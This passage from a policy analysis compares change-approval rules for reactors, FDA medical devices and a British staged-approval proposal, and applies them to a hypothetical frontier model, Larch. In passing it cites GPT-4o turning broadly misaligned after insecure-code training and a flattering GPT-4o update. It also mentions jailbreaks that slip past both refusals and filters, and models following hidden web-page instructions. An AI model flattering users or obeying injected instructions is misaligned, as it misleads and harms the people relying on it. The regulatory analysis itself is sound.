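Suppose an operator replaces the controls on several cooling pumps with digital ones. Each pump may become more reliable, but if all the controls run the same software, one bug could stop every pump at once. If the report considered only single pumps failing, the change meets the sixth criterion and the operator has to ask permission, however reliable the new controls are. A rule based only on average reliability would allow the change without permission.

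When the operator concludes that it doesn't need permission for a change, it must write down why. It keeps the records of changes to the plant until the licence ends and sends the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. The NRC may learn of a change long after the operator makes it, but it can check the reasoning as well as the result. An AI developer that decided an update was routine could easily keep the same kind of record.

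The eighth criterion would require Larch's developer to get permission before replacing one of the benchmarks that supported Larch's original approval, which is stricter than anything AI developers now do. In 1997 NRC staff also considered it invalid to compare results from two different methods, according to NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed overhaul of the rules. An operator that wanted to use a new method had to show that it was valid and apply it to the plant before and after the change, much as Larch's testers would run both versions of Larch in the same scaffold.

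The NRC has proposed relaxing parts of the rule. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, says the proposal may be the most consequential of its kind in a generation. For the first two criteria, operators could use calculated risks, such as the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core, to show that an increase was minimal. They would still have to preserve safety margins and the plant's layers of protection. Operators could also change some calculation methods without permission if the NRC had approved their programme for validating such methods.

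In effect, the NRC would approve a process for checking new methods instead of reviewing each one. That could suit AI, where developers have to replace benchmarks that become too easy for newer models. The proposal still appeared to be pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under the same executive order.

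### Medical devices: approving a change before making it

The maker of a medical device must generally apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again if a change affects the device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Makers of software that improves with retraining would often have to reapply, so the FDA lets makers of AI devices include a predetermined change control plan in their application. If it authorises the plan along with the device, they can make the planned changes without applying again. The AI Act has a similar exemption for changes fixed in advance.

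FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts, which the August 2025 version keeps:

- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes the maker plans, how they would alter the device's performance, and how often they would happen.
- **Modification protocol:** how the maker will manage data, retrain the software, test it and release the update, with pass marks set in advance.
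- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the planned changes, and how the maker will limit the risks.

The FDA recommends including only a limited number of changes in the plan, each specific enough to test. Suitable changes include improving accuracy, accepting new kinds of input and adapting the device to a particular group of patients. If a retrained version misses its pass mark, the plan no longer covers it, and selling it anyway could lead to seizure or an injunction. Makers usually need a new authorisation to alter the plan. The FDA is open to automatically installed updates but suggests that makers set clear boundaries for them.

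Fibresolve, an authorised device from IMVARIA, has used such a plan. It analyses chest scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The first version used only the scan, while the second also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Some of the authors work for IMVARIA.

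Version 2 correctly identified 37 of the 83 sick patients and cleared 191 of the 217 others, in each case three more than version 1. Gains this small could be due to chance, but the plan only required the company to show that the new version was no more than ten percentage points worse. For the share of sick patients identified, the 95% interval ran from 1.2 points worse to 9.1 points better, so version 2 passed.

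A ten-point margin is wide for a device that found only 41% of cases, since it could allow a new version to miss about a quarter of the patients the old one caught. The plan also required new versions to identify at least 30% of sick patients and clear at least 80% of healthy ones, which limits how far repeated updates could lower performance. IMVARIA kept version 1 in the product for patients without a lung-capacity measurement, who made up 29 of the 300 in the study. If the company keeps testing new versions on the same 300 patients, it may gradually tune Fibresolve to them, so it will eventually need new cases.

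Most makers of AI devices had not adopted these plans by 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 168 AI devices that the FDA cleared or approved that year, of which 28 (16.7%) had a plan. More than half of the 28 were in radiology. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* reports a total of over 1,247 authorised AI devices by mid-2025, so devices with plans were probably still a small minority.

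### A British proposal for approval in stages

An approved plan works only for changes that the maker can foresee. Britain's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which advises the government, said in a September 2026 report that as devices become more adaptive, it will be "more difficult and impractical to identify and assure changes" before the devices go on sale (quoted in HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*). The commission still wants the regulator to provide a way to authorise changes in advance, but it also recommends approval in stages.

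Under this proposal, a device could first go to selected healthcare providers that had shown they were ready to use AI safely. These providers would use it with extra controls and collect evidence to support a full authorisation. The approach resembles Utah's acne pilot, though the commission would also consider whether the hospital was ready. The same software might be safe only in hospitals that check its output.

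The commission also proposes that manufacturers report on performance more regularly and describe their risk controls in contracts with hospitals, so that front-line staff don't carry all the responsibility after deployment. These proposals are not law, and MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), the medicines regulator's page for the report, says a cross-government response will follow.

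Frontier developers already release some models in stages, as OpenAI does when it moves a model from staff use to the public. Under the British proposal, a regulator rather than the developer would decide when the evidence justified wider use. For Larch, that could mean six months with a few dozen vetted companies before a public launch. The evidence would be most useful for finding faults that show up in ordinary work, and much less useful for assessing the risk of biological weapons, because vetted companies are unlikely to try to make them.

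### A change plan for Larch

*Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA’s AI Airlock* (Templeman-Coleman, 2026) describes a workshop exercise in which NHS England applied the idea of planned changes to a large language model tool to see how regulation could allow faster updates. The exercise doesn't show how such a plan would perform in use. MHRA's *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report* notes that many modern AI systems are probabilistic and their outputs depend partly on where people use them, so the same update may behave differently in two hospitals.

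A plan for Larch could follow the FDA's three parts:

> For 12 months, the developer may retrain Larch once a month to follow long instructions more reliably. It may use new examples of office work but no new reward signals, and it may not change Larch's tools, filters, customers or computation per answer. Before each release, it will compare the new version with the last fully assessed one, using the same scaffold. The new version must score no more than five points higher on hacking tasks. It must fail on less than 3% of 2,400 harmful requests, and the results must rule out a failure rate more than one point above that of any approved version. Two experienced testers will also try both versions without knowing which is new. The main risks are weaker refusals and stronger hacking skills, and the existing filters and account checks will limit the harm if the tests miss either. The developer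 will release each version to 1% of users for a week and keep the previous one ready to restore within an hour. The developer must seek a new approval if a version fails a test or if it wants to make any other change.

The plan would replace up to 12 full reviews, which would take a review team 36 weeks at three weeks each. It would not cover any of the six changes from Larch's first year, so the developer would still have to ask before adding a browser or publishing the weights. Because the plan bans new reward signals, OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update would also have needed review, whatever its test scores.

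However, the plan can specify only what the engineers will do. GPT-4o became generally misaligned after training on insecure code, which nobody would have predicted from a description of the task. A reviewer who approved monthly training on office work would rely mainly on the tests, the blind trial and the week with 1% of users to catch a similar surprise.

The plan also has to specify which earlier version to use for comparison, and the three industries do this differently.

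| Industry | Changes a company can make without a new application | What the comparison uses |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Minor changes, under a method the FAA accepts | The certified design, with earlier changes taken into account when the FAA judges significance |
| Reactors | Changes that meet none of the eight criteria | The plant as last changed |
| AI medical devices | Changes in an authorised plan | For Fibresolve, the version the FDA originally authorised |

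The nuclear rule treats changes the operator has already made as part of the safety report, so a long series of minimal increases in risk could add up. Fibresolve's maker avoided this by comparing its update with the original version. The FDA also limits drift from one product to the next. A maker that uses an existing device as the standard for a new one must compare the new device with the existing device as the FDA authorised it, before any planned changes were made.

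### What frontier models lack

A reactor has a design basis, which is the set of conditions and limits its designers relied on, and the operator and the NRC work from the same written version. The operator can check a proposed change against the list of accidents in the safety report. Frontier developers have no agreed list. The closest equivalent is the set of conditions that the EU code requires in a Model Report, but each company writes its own. Larch's developer could list "carries out a cyber attack" as an accident and leave out "follows hidden instructions on a web page". It could then correctly report that adding a browser created no new way for a cyber attack to happen.

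AI developers also lack the failure rates that aviation and nuclear engineers use. To show that an aircraft has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour, engineers measure how often its parts fail and combine the figures, rather than flying it for a billion hours. If each of two independent sensors fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. MCAS lacked this protection because it relied on one sensor at a time.

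The same calculation can give a false result for AI safeguards. Suppose Larch's refusals miss 1% of harmful requests and its filters also miss 1%. If the failures were independent, only one harmful request in 10,000 would get past both. But a jailbreak that fools the model may also hide the request from the filters. If half of the requests that get past the refusals also get past the filters, one in 200 gets past both, 50 times as many. Unlike mechanical wear, attackers also change their methods when one stops working. The lack of figures for these effects is a good reason to share OpenAI's doubts about how rigorous AI safety cases can be at present.

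The hardest problem to solve may be that general-purpose models have no bounded use. Fibresolve examines chest scans for signs of one disease, so a test on 300 patients can show fairly well whether an update has made it worse. Larch, by contrast, writes code, answers medical questions and orders furniture. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that the risks of general-purpose models cannot be evaluated properly without a defined range of operation. Khlaaf suggests adopting the operational design domain used in automated driving, which sets out the conditions in which a system is meant to work.

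Other researchers disagree about how well the medical approach would work for AI. Stein and Dunlop (2023) argue in *Safe before sale*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, that regulators should apply lessons from the FDA to the large models that other products rely on. Developers would be responsible for proving safety, and checks would continue after release. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue in *An FDA for AI?* that approval rules fit frontier AI poorly if regulators apply them in a simple way, because the product is hard to define, the possible harms are deeply uncertain, and many organisations take part in building and using a model. They think that better testing and experience with other AI rules could overcome some of these difficulties.

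Their point about defining the product is the strongest objection to using FDA-style plans for a whole frontier model. It applies much less to a company that builds a narrow product on one, such as a tool that summarises hospital letters, because that company can state the intended use, collect representative letters and count the errors after each update. The developer of the underlying model can still use a plan for routine retraining, as Larch's would, but it should expect to seek new approval whenever it gives the model new powers or finds that the model has become much more capable.
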